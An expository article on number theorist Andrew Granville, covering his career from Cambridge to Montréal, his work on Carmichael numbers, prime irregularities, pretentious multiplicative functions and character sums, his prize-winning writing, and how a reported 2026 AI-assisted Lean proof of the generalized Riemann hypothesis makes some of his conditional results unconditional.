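# Andrew Granville: a career in number theory, and writing on proof and AI

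## Who is Andrew Granville, and what path led from Cambridge to Montréal?

Andrew Granville (born 1962) is a British mathematician at the Université de Montréal. He works in analytic number theory, which uses calculus and complex analysis to study whole numbers, especially primes. He and two colleagues proved that there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. He and Kannan Soundararajan of Stanford developed the "pretentious" approach to analytic number theory, which is based on measuring how closely one function resembles another. He has also won prizes for expository writing, co-written the graphic novel *Prime Suspects* and published articles on what mathematicians accept as a proof.

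Those last articles get a hearing partly because of Granville's experience as a working mathematician. By 2023 he had written more than 175 papers, according to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, in which he said that proof makes up 95% of a mathematician's work. His field matters too, because two recent cases that raised the question sharply both come from number theory. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture that ran to more than 500 pages and that almost nobody could follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

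### Cambridge, Queen's and Fermat's Last Theorem

Granville took a BA at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1983 and a Certificate of Advanced Studies, with distinction, in 1984, according to the Canadian Mathematical Society's prize citation, *2006 Jeffery-Williams Prize* (2006). He had not planned to go into research. He was adapting a Martin Amis novel for the screen, and graduate school let him avoid a desk job while he looked for money to make the film, which was never made. Granville told the interviewer Ivars Peterson that he chose Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, because he had read a book by Paulo Ribenboim, a Brazilian number theorist there, and liked the way he wrote. He completed his doctorate under Ribenboim in 1987.

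The topic was Fermat's Last Theorem, then still unproved, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1985 Granville showed that the theorem holds for 100% of exponents n, and he set out the argument in a prize lecture, *Primes, postdocs and pretentiousness* (Granville, 2022). It starts from a theorem that Gerd Faltings proved in 1983, which implies that for each prime p above 3, the equation xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ has only finitely many solutions without a common factor, so z cannot exceed some bound Bₚ. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n = mp is a multiple of p. Then aᵐ, bᵐ and cᵐ solve the equation with exponent p, so cᵐ is at most Bₚ. Since c is at least 2, m is at most log₂ Bₚ. Fermat's claim can therefore fail for only finitely many multiples of p. Almost all whole numbers have a prime factor between 5 and some large N, and the share that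 do not shrinks to zero as N grows. The exponents for which the claim could fail therefore make up 0% of the total.

Even with 100% of exponents covered, infinitely many exceptions could have remained. The argument does not settle any prime exponent, because it does not rule out m = 1. Prime exponents are the hard part of the problem, and they too make up 0% of whole numbers.

In his thesis work of 1985 and 1986, Granville studied the first case of Fermat's Last Theorem for prime exponents, where the exponent p divides none of x, y and z. Arthur Wieferich had shown in 1909 that if the first case fails for p, then p² divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1. Only two primes below 3 × 10¹⁸ have that property, 1093 and 3511. Granville found a method for proving the same condition with any other prime q in place of 2, but each new q required linear algebra on symbolic matrices too large for the computers of the time.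 "I wanted to do a calculation, and it couldn't be done," he told Peterson. The makers of Maple, a computer algebra system at Waterloo, then invited him to help design a package for large linear algebra. With it, Granville and Michael Monagan established the condition for all 24 primes q up to 89. A prime exponent must be very large to meet so many conditions at once, and in 1988 they concluded that the first case holds for all prime exponents up to 714,591,416,091,389.

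The Canadian Mathematical Society says the thesis contained some of the best results then known on the problem. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents has since superseded them. Wiles announced it in June 1993, in a Cambridge lecture that Granville attended, and finished it in 1994. The approach through Faltings's theorem remained useful. In 1995 Granville and Henri Darmon applied a subtler version of it to equations of the form xᵖ + y^q = zʳ with three different exponents, which Wiles's theorem does not cover. They showed that if 1/p + 1/q + 1/r is less than 1, each such equation has only finitely many solutions in which x and y share no factor.

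### Toronto, and what analytic number theory studies

After his doctorate, Granville waited a long time before the University of Toronto offered him a postdoctoral post with John Friedlander, which he held from 1987 to 1989. He had written his thesis in algebraic number theory, which studies whole numbers through larger number systems and their structure. Friedlander was an analytic number theorist, and Granville took the post as a chance to change direction.

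Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, roughly one number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up that density gives an estimate of the number of primes below any point. For a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. The prime number theorem states that the error becomes negligible as a percentage, but it is much harder to determine how large the error can get in absolute terms.

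In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked that error to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way, this sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime. The sum only makes sense when s has real part greater than 1, but the function extends naturally to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function has zeros at the negative even integers, which number theorists call trivial. Its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and their positions determine how far the count of primes strays from the estimate. The Riemann hypothesis is that these nontrivial zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. If so, the error never gets much larger than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. A nontrivial zero with any other real part would force larger errors. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s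 Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quoted Alpöge describing the hypothesis as a demand for "optimal control on the count of prime numbers of a given size".

Granville's 2022 lecture included an equivalent version of the Riemann hypothesis without complex numbers. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 10 = 2 × 5 gets +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the two signs balancing out on average. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a much stronger statement, that the running total up to x stays below x to the power 1/2 + ε, for any fixed positive ε, once x is large enough. A running total of fair coin tosses behaves about the same way.

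Much of the work with Friedlander concerned primes in arithmetic progressions, which are primes that leave a given remainder when divided by some number q. For example, every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run half leave each remainder. To tell these classes apart, number theorists change the signs in the zeta function according to a repeating pattern. For division by 4 this gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which is an L-function. Every q has suitable patterns, each with its own L-function, and the zeta function is the simplest of the family. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of all these functions lie on the same line, at real part 1/2.

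Granville's article *Pretentiousness in analytic number theory* compared three answers to the question of how far one has to count before the primes divide evenly among the possible remainders on division by q. Calculations suggest that counting to just beyond q is enough. The generalized Riemann hypothesis, unproved when the article was written, implies that just beyond q² is enough. The best result without it required counting much further, to numbers whose logarithm is a power of q.

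The second answer is now a theorem, because Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks fully formal proofs. Williams reported that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

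In the 2022 lecture, Granville marked the generalized Riemann hypothesis "Too hard!" and named a more moderate "life goal" of proving that there are no Siegel zeros. A Siegel zero is a hypothetical real zero of an L-function very close to 1, and even one would spoil many estimates about primes in arithmetic progressions. The generalized Riemann hypothesis rules out such zeros, so the 2026 proof, which is not by Granville, also achieves his goal.

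### Georgia, Montréal and London

After Toronto, Granville spent two years (1989–91) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he worked with Enrico Bombieri. The University of Georgia hired him as an assistant professor in 1991 and promoted him to associate professor in 1993. From 1995 he was a full professor there and held the David C. Barrow Chair of Mathematics. In 2002 he returned to Canada to take up a Canada Research Chair at the Université de Montréal, where he has been based since.

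Granville also held a chair at University College London, which short biographies often omit. *Andrew Granville*, his member's page at Academia Europaea, which elected him in 2015, lists him as Chair of Mathematics there from 2015, alongside the Montréal chair. Two awards came with the London post. The first was a Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award, part of a scheme that helps British universities attract scientists from overseas and retain their own. The University of Warwick's *Wolfson Awards*, a copy of the announcement, gives his affiliation as University College London and his project as an alternative approach to analytic number theory. The second was a European Research Council Advanced Grant for the same programme, which ran from 1 August 2015 to 31 July 2020, according to Up2Europe's *An alternative development of analytic number theory and applications*. In the final report,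 CORDIS's *An alternative development of analytic number theory and applications*, Granville described a London group with four postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students.

Granville kept his position in Montréal while he held the London post. The abstract of his 2016 plenary lecture, *The pretentious Riemann Hypothesis and beyond*, gives both affiliations, and students of his took doctorates in Montréal in 2017 and 2019. It is less clear when the London post ended. Academia Europaea still listed it as current in March 2024, but a Canadian prize announcement from February 2021 and the 2023 Quanta interview mention only Montréal. It most likely ended with the grant or soon after.

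### Research honours

In 1994, the year the Carmichael proof appeared, Granville gave an invited lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Zürich. In 1999, the Canadian Number Theory Association awarded him the first Ribenboim Prize, a prize for research in number theory named after his supervisor.

The citation for the 2006 Jeffery-Williams Prize, which the Canadian Mathematical Society gives for outstanding contributions to research, is the most specific. It covers Carmichael numbers, irregularities in the distribution of primes (with Friedlander, and later with Soundararajan), and squares in arithmetic progressions (with Bombieri and János Pintz). It also singles out a paper with Harold Stark, in which they showed that a strong form of the abc conjecture would rule out Siegel zeros for one class of L-functions. That conclusion no longer depends on the abc conjecture, so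 the paper's remaining interest is the link between two problems that look unrelated.

The Royal Society of Canada elected Granville a fellow in the same year, and the American Mathematical Society did so in 2012, both for a body of work rather than a single theorem. In 2021 he won the CRM-Fields-PIMS Prize, which Canada's three mathematics institutes award jointly for research done mainly in Canada or in affiliation with a Canadian university. The Fields Institute's announcement, *2021 CRM-Fields-PIMS Prize awarded to Andrew Granville* (2021), cites his contributions to analytic number theory, arithmetic geometry and the theory of algorithms, but gives nearly as much space to the people he had trained.

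### Students, postdocs and James Maynard

By October 2015 Granville had supervised, or was supervising, 27 doctoral students and had advised 32 postdocs, according to Academia Europaea. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 24 completed doctorates, including some finished after that date: nine at Georgia, ten at Montréal (some jointly with European universities), four at University College London, all in 2020, and one at Shandong. The counts differ partly because the first includes students who had not finished and the second relies on people sending in names. One of the Georgia students, Ernie Croot, finished his doctorate in 2000 and went on to prove Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham's conjecture that, however one colours the whole numbers above 1 with a fixed number of colours, some finite set of numbers of the same colour has reciprocals that add up to 1.

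Several of the Montréal postdocs changed Granville's work. Adam Harper, who was there in 2012–13, found a better-motivated proof of a theorem central to the pretentious approach, so Granville and Soundararajan had to rewrite their book on the subject from scratch. Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, who came in 2014–15, shared a New Horizons in Mathematics Prize in 2019.

The best known of them is James Maynard, and the background to his year in Montréal is a failed proof about gaps between primes. Primes near x are about log x apart on average, but number theorists expect infinitely many pairs only 2 apart, the twin primes. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a proof that some gaps are arbitrarily small compared with the average. They used new weights in a sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of small primes. Parts of the argument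 rested on plausible lemmas whose proofs were only sketched. Granville and Soundararajan showed that the lemmas would imply infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes at most 16 apart, which was far beyond anything known. They then found the mistake in one of the lemmas.

The weights themselves were sound. When Ben Green visited Montréal in 2004, stuck on a step in a project with Terence Tao, Granville suggested that sieve weights might help, and those of Goldston and Yıldırım supplied the technical details. Green and Tao then proved that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım later repaired the work on gaps, and Yitang Zhang built on it to show that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70 million apart. Zhang's proof required a very difficult extension of a classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions.

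Maynard spent 2013–14 in Montréal as a postdoctoral fellow, on leave from a fellowship at Magdalen College, Oxford, according to Academia Europaea's *James Maynard*. He found a change to the sieve that made the difficult extension unnecessary. His result, published in 2015, reduced the gap to 600 using only the classical theorem, and also showed that three, four or any larger number of primes occur infinitely often within a bounded distance. Tao reached very similar results at the same time. Towards the end of the year Maynard turned to unusually large gaps, where Erdős had offered $10,000 for improving a bound. Maynard improved it, as did Tao, Green, Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin. Maynard had arrived with an Oxford doctorate under Roger Heath-Brown, and the idea for the new sieve was his own, so Granville's part was to host him in a department where people had been working on these weights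 for a decade.

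## What did Granville's research show about primes and L-functions?

### Carmichael numbers

Granville's best-known theorem dates from his years at the University of Georgia, where W. R. "Red" Alford and Carl Pomerance were his colleagues. It concerns a quick test for primes. Pierre de Fermat discovered that if n is prime, then n divides aⁿ − a for every whole number a. A computer can check this for a chosen a without factoring n, and if n fails for even one a, it is composite. Carmichael numbers are the composite numbers that pass this test for every a.

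Alwin Korselt found a way to recognise Carmichael numbers in 1899, and *Two Contradictory Conjectures Concerning Carmichael Numbers* (Granville and Pomerance, 2001) starts from his criterion. An odd composite number n is a Carmichael number if and only if it is a product of distinct primes and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of those primes p. The smallest example is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, where 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The criterion works because, by Fermat's theorem, a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p unless p divides a. If n − 1 is a multiple of p − 1, then a^(n−1) also leaves remainder 1, so p divides aⁿ − a. If this holds for every prime factor of n and none of them repeats, n divides aⁿ − a.

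In *There are infinitely many Carmichael numbers* (Annals of Mathematics, 1994), Alford, Granville and Pomerance proved that there are more than x^(2/7) Carmichael numbers up to x when x is large enough. For x = 10¹⁶, x^(2/7) is about 37,000, and the true count is 246,683.

Their proof develops an idea that Erdős published in 1956. He started with a number L that has many divisors and collected the primes p for which p − 1 divides L. If a product n of some of these primes leaves remainder 1 when divided by L, then L divides n − 1. Each p − 1 therefore divides n − 1 too, which makes n a Carmichael number. For L = 120, the usable primes are 7, 11, 13, 31, 41 and 61. The product 7 × 11 × 13 × 41 = 41,041 is 1 more than a multiple of 120, so it is a Carmichael number.

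For a larger L, there can be far more products than remainders modulo L, so one would expect many of the products to leave remainder 1. Counting alone proves only that two products leave the same remainder, which need not be 1. No one could prove, either, that a suitable L always has enough primes. Alford chose one large L and proved that its primes yield at least 2¹²⁸ − 1 Carmichael numbers, and that calculation inspired the general proof.

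Wright (2024) followed the 1994 argument step by step in *Carmichael Numbers with a Prime Number of Prime Factors*. That argument takes L to be a product of many primes q for which q − 1 has only small prime factors. It then seeks primes of the form p = dk + 1, where d divides L and k shares no factor with L. After a few primes are removed from L to avoid exceptional moduli, a theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions guarantees that each divisor d has many values of k that make dk + 1 prime. There are so many divisors d compared with possible values of k that some single k must work for a huge number of them, and fixing that k gives a large stock of primes.

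The remaining step is to find some of these primes whose product leaves remainder 1 modulo L. The remainders that share no factor with L form a finite abelian group, a set in which one can multiply and divide, and multiply in any order. Let |G| be the size of such a group. Each element has a smallest positive exponent that raises it to 1, and m is the largest of these exponents. Any list of at least m(1 + log(|G|/m)) elements then contains some whose product is 1. Here m is small because the numbers q − 1 have only small prime factors, and there are many more primes available than the theorem requires. The resulting product n leaves remainder 1 modulo L, and also modulo k because every prime dk + 1 does. So kL divides n − 1. Each p − 1 = dk divides kL and therefore n − 1, so n satisfies Korselt's criterion.

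The exponent 2/7 comes from two numbers. The first is 5/12, because the theorem on progressions holds for moduli up to x^(5/12). The second is 1 − 1/(2√e), about 0.697, which comes from Friedlander's result on primes q for which q − 1 has only small prime factors. Their product is about 0.290, just above 2/7.

Erdős had conjectured a much larger count, x^(1−o(1)), meaning that the exponent approaches 1. Daniel Shanks doubted that anyone would even find an x with more than √x Carmichael numbers below it, and the data were consistent with his doubt: up to 10¹⁶ there are fewer than x^0.337. Granville and Pomerance looked for an explanation under which both men could be right. They sorted Carmichael numbers into families by the ratios of the numbers p − 1, where p runs over the prime factors. For 7 × 13 × 19 these numbers are 6, 12 and 18, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and the next member of the family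 is 37 × 73 × 109. They called a Carmichael number primitive if it is the smallest in its family. Non-primitive numbers made up 61% of the Carmichael numbers with three prime factors up to 10¹⁶ and 75% up to 10²⁰, but only 3% of all Carmichael numbers up to 10¹⁶. Granville and Pomerance conjectured that, for each fixed k, about x^(1/k) Carmichael numbers up to x have exactly k prime factors, and that those with very many prime factors eventually far outnumber the rest. They estimated that the total count is unlikely to pass √x before x reaches 10¹⁰⁰, so computation cannot settle the question directly.

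Larsen and Wright (2025) have since proved part of that picture in *Carmichael Numbers with a Specified Number of Prime Factors*, showing that for every sufficiently large R there is a Carmichael number with exactly R prime factors. Explicit constructions had already produced one for every R from 3 to 10 billion. In 2024, Wright still listed as a conjecture the stronger claim that there are infinitely many for a given R.

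The theorem means that no finite list of exceptions can repair Fermat's primality test. In its usual form, the test checks whether a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. A Carmichael number fails only if a shares a factor with it, as PrimePages' *Carmichael number* explains, and a random choice of a almost never does when all the factors are large. The Canadian Mathematical Society credited the theorem with showing that many commercial tests had wrongly certified composite numbers as prime. However, mathematicians had known individual Carmichael numbers since 1910, and by the 1970s they had a stronger test, the Miller–Rabin test, in which at least three quarters of the possible choices of a show that an odd composite number is composite. In a companion paper of 1994, Alford, Granville and Pomerance showed that no fixed finite list of choices is enough for this test either, because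 infinitely many Carmichael numbers pass it for every a on the list.

### Irregularities in the primes

In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as if they were random. In his model each number n is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. The chance that C(log x)² consecutive numbers near x all fail to be prime is then about x^(−C). Such a run could start at about x places, so runs of this length should keep appearing if C is below 1 and eventually stop appearing if C is above 1. Cramér therefore conjectured that the largest gaps between primes up to x are about (log x)².

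The model ignores divisibility by small primes. Half of its "primes" are even, and it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the model also fails for intervals whose length is a fixed power of log x. It predicts a nearly constant number of primes in these intervals, but some contain more than predicted and others fewer, by a fixed percentage, however large x becomes.

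Granville's correction, from 1994 and 1995, accounts for divisibility by small primes. One chooses a threshold T, discards every number with a prime factor up to T, and raises the probability for the remaining numbers to compensate. *A Note on the Cramér-Granville Model* (Táfula, 2025) gives the probability for a remaining number n as 1/log n multiplied by 1/(1 − 1/p) for each prime p up to T. With T = 3, the multiplier is 2 × 3/2 = 3. A number near a million then has probability 0 if it is divisible by 2 or 3 and about 22% otherwise, compared with 7% for every number in Cramér's model.

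The correction changes the prediction for gaps. Suppose T is slightly smaller than log x, and P is the product of the primes up to T. In a run of numbers that begins just after a multiple of P, the number in position j can be prime only if j has no prime factor up to T. Among the positions up to T², those that meet this condition are essentially the primes, which gives about T²/(2 log T) candidates. A typical run of the same length has about e^(−γ)T²/log T candidates, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577…. The runs after multiples of P therefore have only e^γ/2, or 89%, of the usual number of candidates, and must be 1/0.89 times as long to be equally likely to contain a prime. So the largest gaps should reach at least 2e^(−γ) ≈ 1.12 times (log x)². The prediction is only a lower bound because runs with other starting points may have even fewer candidates.

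Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao compared the two predictions in *Long Gaps Between Primes* and judged both well beyond the reach of their methods. Computation hasn't shown which is correct either. In exhaustive searches up to 2⁶⁴, the largest ratio of a gap to (log x)² above the prime 7 is about 0.92, for a gap of 1,132. Granville's argument has better theoretical support, since Maier's theorem contradicts Cramér's model and agrees with the corrected one, but his argument is still a heuristic for the largest gaps.

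The same effect limits how evenly primes can spread over arithmetic progressions. Peter Elliott and Heini Halberstam had conjectured that the primes up to x divide almost evenly among the possible remainders, on average over moduli q as large as x divided by some power of log x. In *Limitations to the equi-distribution of primes* (1989), Friedlander and Granville proved that this fails for every such power. Maier had arranged numbers in a grid with short intervals as rows and progressions with difference P as columns. The primes spread evenly over the columns that can contain any, so their total depends on the number of such columns. When that number differs from the average, some rows must contain too many or too few primes. Friedlander and Granville replaced the intervals in the rows with arithmetic progressions. Their theorem leaves open the weaker and more useful form of the conjecture,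 where q goes only up to x^(1−ε) for some fixed positive ε.

Granville and Soundararajan showed in 2007 that other sequences behave like the primes in this respect. Their "uncertainty principle" applies to sequences in which the share of terms divisible by a whole number d follows a simple multiplicative rule that differs enough from the rule for all whole numbers. Such a sequence, for example the sums of two squares, cannot be evenly distributed both in short intervals and in arithmetic progressions. The name comes from Fourier analysis, where a function and its transform cannot both be sharply concentrated.

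Mathematicians still use the corrected model, now often to prove theorems about random sets. Táfula used it to show that a set of whole numbers exists that satisfies the expected formulas for Goldbach's problem (writing even numbers as sums of two primes) and for a wide range of prime patterns. The set contains at least about e^γ x log log x/(log x)² actual primes up to x. Those are a vanishing share of all primes, so the result does not prove the formulas for the primes themselves.

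Banks (2026), in *Products of Two Elements of Granville's Random Model in Residue Classes*, studied a conjecture of Erdős, Andrew Odlyzko and András Sárközy that, for every large q, each remainder class sharing no factor with q contains a product of two primes no larger than q. Banks proved the analogue for Granville's random set, even with the two factors limited to q^Θ for any fixed Θ above 3/4. The same holds in Cramér's model, so the result does not favour Granville's correction over the original. It does distinguish Granville's model from one that Banks, Ford and Tao had proposed, which deletes a random remainder class for each small prime. With probability 1/2 that model deletes the odd numbers, leaving only even ones, so the analogue fails for every even q.

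### The pretentious approach

Instead of the zeros of L-functions, Granville and Soundararajan's approach works directly with multiplicative functions, meaning functions f on the positive integers with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) whenever m and n share no prime factor. They consider functions whose values are at most 1 in size, and define the distance between two of them by

D(f, g; x)² = Σ (1 − Re f(p)·g̅(p))/p, summed over the primes p ≤ x.

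Here g̅(p) is the complex conjugate of g(p), and Re is the real part. When f(p) and g(p) have absolute value 1, the term for p is 0 if they are equal and 2/p if they are opposite. The two authors say that f "pretends" to be g when the distance is small.

One example is the Liouville function λ, the ±1 function from Granville's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Since λ is −1 at every prime, its squared distance from the constant function 1 is twice the sum of 1/p over the primes p up to x. For x equal to one million, the sum is 2.887 and the squared distance is about 5.8. The sum grows like log log x, so the distance tends to infinity, but very slowly. At x = 10¹⁰⁰ its square is only 11.4. A function that multiplies like λ but is −1 only at 2 and 3, and 1 at every other prime, has squared distance 2/2 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67 from the constant 1 however large x is. The average value of this function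 is 1/6, while that of λ is 0.

Gábor Halász had proved in 1968 that the average of f up to x is close to zero unless f pretends to be one of the functions n^(it), which move slowly around the unit circle as n grows. A modern form of his theorem bounds the average using M, the smallest squared distance up to x between f and n^(it) for t between −log x and log x. The average is at most a constant times (1 + M)e^(−M) + log log x/log x. Harper found the better-motivated proof of this theorem.

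Deriving the prime number theorem from it requires showing that λ is not close to n^(it) for any such t. The distance satisfies a form of the triangle inequality, so if λ were close to n^(it), then λ² would be close to n^(2it). But λ² is always 1, and the values p^(2it) keep moving around the unit circle as p grows, so they cannot stay close to 1 unless t is tiny. If t is tiny, λ would have to be close to 1 itself, which the calculation above rules out. The argument does not use the zeros of the zeta function.

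The pretentious approach loses precision because Halász's theorem applies to so many functions that its error term cannot be much smaller than 1/log x. The classical method gives a far smaller error for primes. In 2013 Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, later Granville's colleague in Montréal, narrowed that gap by using pretentious methods to recover the best error terms then known for primes in progressions. The approach has also worked on problems where the theory of zeros gives little help. In 2015 Matomäki and Radziwiłł proved that a real multiplicative function of this kind has nearly the same average in almost all short intervals as in long ones, even if the length of the short intervals grows arbitrarily slowly. Tao used a development of their work that year to solve Erdős's discrepancy problem. He showed that for every sequence of +1s and −1s and every bound C, there is a number d, which may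 depend on C, such that the running total of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d, … at some point exceeds C in size.

Granville and Soundararajan's own most striking application was to character sums. A Dirichlet character modulo q, written χ, is one of the repeating patterns that define L-functions. For any χ except the trivial pattern of 0s and 1s, the values over a full period add up to 0. In 1918, George Pólya and Ivan Vinogradov independently proved that the size of a partial sum is at most a constant times √q log q. In 2007, Granville and Soundararajan became the first to improve the power of log q for a broad class of characters, those of odd order, for which some odd power of χ takes only the values 0 and 1. For order 3 they reduced the exponent from 1 to about 0.91, and Leo Goldmakher soon lowered it to about 0.83.

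They first showed that a partial sum can be very large only if χ pretends to be a character ξ with a much smaller modulus and with ξ(−1) = −χ(−1). If χ has order 3, then χ(−1) = 1, so ξ(−1) = −1 and ξ must have even order. The values of χ are cube roots of 1, so they cannot match such a ξ closely. Suppose ξ takes the values 1 and −1. At the primes where ξ is −1, the best cube root gives a real part of 1/2 in the distance formula instead of 1, which is an average shortfall of 1/4 over all primes. Other choices of ξ give a smaller shortfall, but it is never below 0.173, and this number determines the saving.

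### Siegel zeros and the abc conjecture

In 2000 Granville and Stark showed that a strong form of the abc conjecture would rule out Siegel zeros for the L-functions of imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems obtained by adjoining √−d to the fractions. The abc conjecture is that if a + b = c and the three numbers share no factor, then c cannot be much larger than the product of the distinct primes dividing them. The strong form applies uniformly to larger number systems. For each imaginary quadratic field, the equation u³ − v² = 1728 has a very large solution. The strong form limits the size of that solution in terms of the field's class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails. The class number therefore cannot be as small as a Siegel zero would make it.

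### What the 2026 proof makes unconditional

Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. Granville's conditional theorems usually need the generalized form, so whether they still depend on an unproved assumption is determined by which L-functions the new theorem covers. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified only the statement about the zeta function. Rubinstein checked the rest of the formal proof, including the theorems on Dirichlet L-functions, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the general statement covers the L-function of every Dirichlet character.

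That includes the L-functions behind primes in progressions, character sums and Siegel zeros. It does not include all Dedekind zeta functions, the counterparts of the zeta function for larger number systems. The Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions is called the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, described as the next target. Axiom Math, an AI company, proved it for two large classes of number fields in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), with a formal proof that assumes three published theorems. The results discussed here need only Dirichlet L-functions.

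The largest change is to character sums. Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan showed in 1977 that the generalized Riemann hypothesis reduces the Pólya–Vinogradov bound to a constant times √q log log q, and Granville and Soundararajan had a smaller bound for characters of odd order. Both bounds are now theorems, and they are stronger than the 2007 improvement that needed no hypothesis. For a q of 100 digits, (log q)^0.83 is about 90, while log log q is about 5.4. Another conditional theorem of Granville and Soundararajan, from 2001, shows that the values of a character begin to cancel in sums up to (log q)^A, where A grows to infinity as slowly as one likes. Earlier unconditional results for general characters required sums up to about q^(1/4).

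The generalized Riemann hypothesis also improves the lower bound on the count of Carmichael numbers, because it gives the required supply of primes for moduli up to nearly x^(1/2), with no exceptional moduli to avoid. Replacing 5/12 by 1/2 in the 1994 calculation raises the exponent from 0.290 to 0.348, which is higher than later refinements had achieved unconditionally. Erdős's x^(1−o(1)) remains conditional, because it requires information about moduli far beyond √x. The hypothesis also strengthens the Miller–Rabin test. Under the hypothesis, for every odd composite n, some a below 2(log n)² shows that n is composite, so testing every such a can prove that a number is prime.

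Granville and Stark's conclusion about Siegel zeros was already a theorem six weeks before Alpöge's announcement. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) proved with the AI system AxiomProver that no Dedekind zeta function has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The Dedekind zeta function of a quadratic field is the ordinary zeta function times the L-function of a real character, so the theorem also rules out zeros of that L-function this close to 1.

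Granville's work on irregularities assumed no unproven hypothesis, and the failures that he and Friedlander found occur for q close to x, where the generalized Riemann hypothesis gives no useful bound. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is also not enough to prove the conjecture that Banks studied. It bounds the error from each character well enough, but there are so many characters that the combined bound is larger than the main term. For gaps between primes, the Riemann hypothesis gives an upper bound of about √x log x. Near 10¹⁸, that bound is roughly 41 billion, while Granville predicts that the largest gaps are about 1,900.

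## How did Granville write about mathematics for wider audiences?

Granville chose his doctoral supervisor partly because of how the supervisor wrote, and he told Peterson that writing had become more important to him over his career. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has given him five prizes for articles that explain mathematics to non-specialists. Most of these articles suit readers who have taken a university course or two in the subject. He and his sister wrote the graphic novel *Prime Suspects* to try to reach a wider audience.

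The first prize-winning article was "Zaphod Beeblebrox's Brain and the Fifty-ninth Row of Pascal's Triangle" (1992), whose title borrows a two-headed character from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It won the 1995 Hasse Prize, which, according to MAA's *Merten M. Hasse Prize*, goes to authors under forty. In Pascal's triangle, each inner entry is the sum of the two entries above it. Granville studied the remainders when the entries are divided by a power of a prime, and MAA singles out the "patterns and non-patterns" for the prime 2. The number of odd entries in a row is always a power of 2. If the odd entries are sorted by their remainders on division by 4 or by 8, the number with each remainder is either zero or a power of 2. This pattern fails for division by 16, because six of the 32 odd entries in row 59 (counting the top row as row 0) leave remainder 1.

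### A fast and certain test for primes

Granville's best-known article grew out of a lecture at the American Mathematical Society's annual meeting in 2004. Two years earlier, three computer scientists in Kanpur, India, had solved an old problem about recognising primes. Manindra Agrawal was on the faculty there, and Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had just finished their bachelor's theses.

Granville (2004), in *It Is Easy to Determine Whether a Given Integer Is Prime*, began with Carl Friedrich Gauss's 1801 complaint that the known methods required "intolerable labor" for large numbers. He explained that trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to √n, takes about 2^(d/2) steps when n has d binary digits, so two more digits double the work. A polynomial-time test takes at most c·dᴬ steps for some fixed numbers c and A. The problem was to find a polynomial-time test that provably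 always gives the right answer.

Granville led up to the solution through simpler ideas, showing where each one falls short. By Wilson's theorem, n is prime exactly when it divides (n − 1)! + 1, but nobody knows a fast way to compute the factorial. Fermat's test is fast, but some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass it. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that, for an odd prime n, a square leaves remainder 1 on division by n only if the number squared leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. Granville tried it on 949. The power 64⁹⁴⁸ leaves remainder 1, as it would for a prime, and so does its square root, 64⁴⁷⁴. The next square root, 64²³⁷, leaves remainder 220. Since 220² = 48,400 is 1 more than 51 × 949, the number 949 cannot be prime. He called 64 a "witness" to this. When n is composite, most choices are witnesses, so if a hundred random choices produce none, n is almost certainly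 prime. Granville called such numbers "industrial strength primes". They are good enough for cryptography, but the test does not prove that they are prime.

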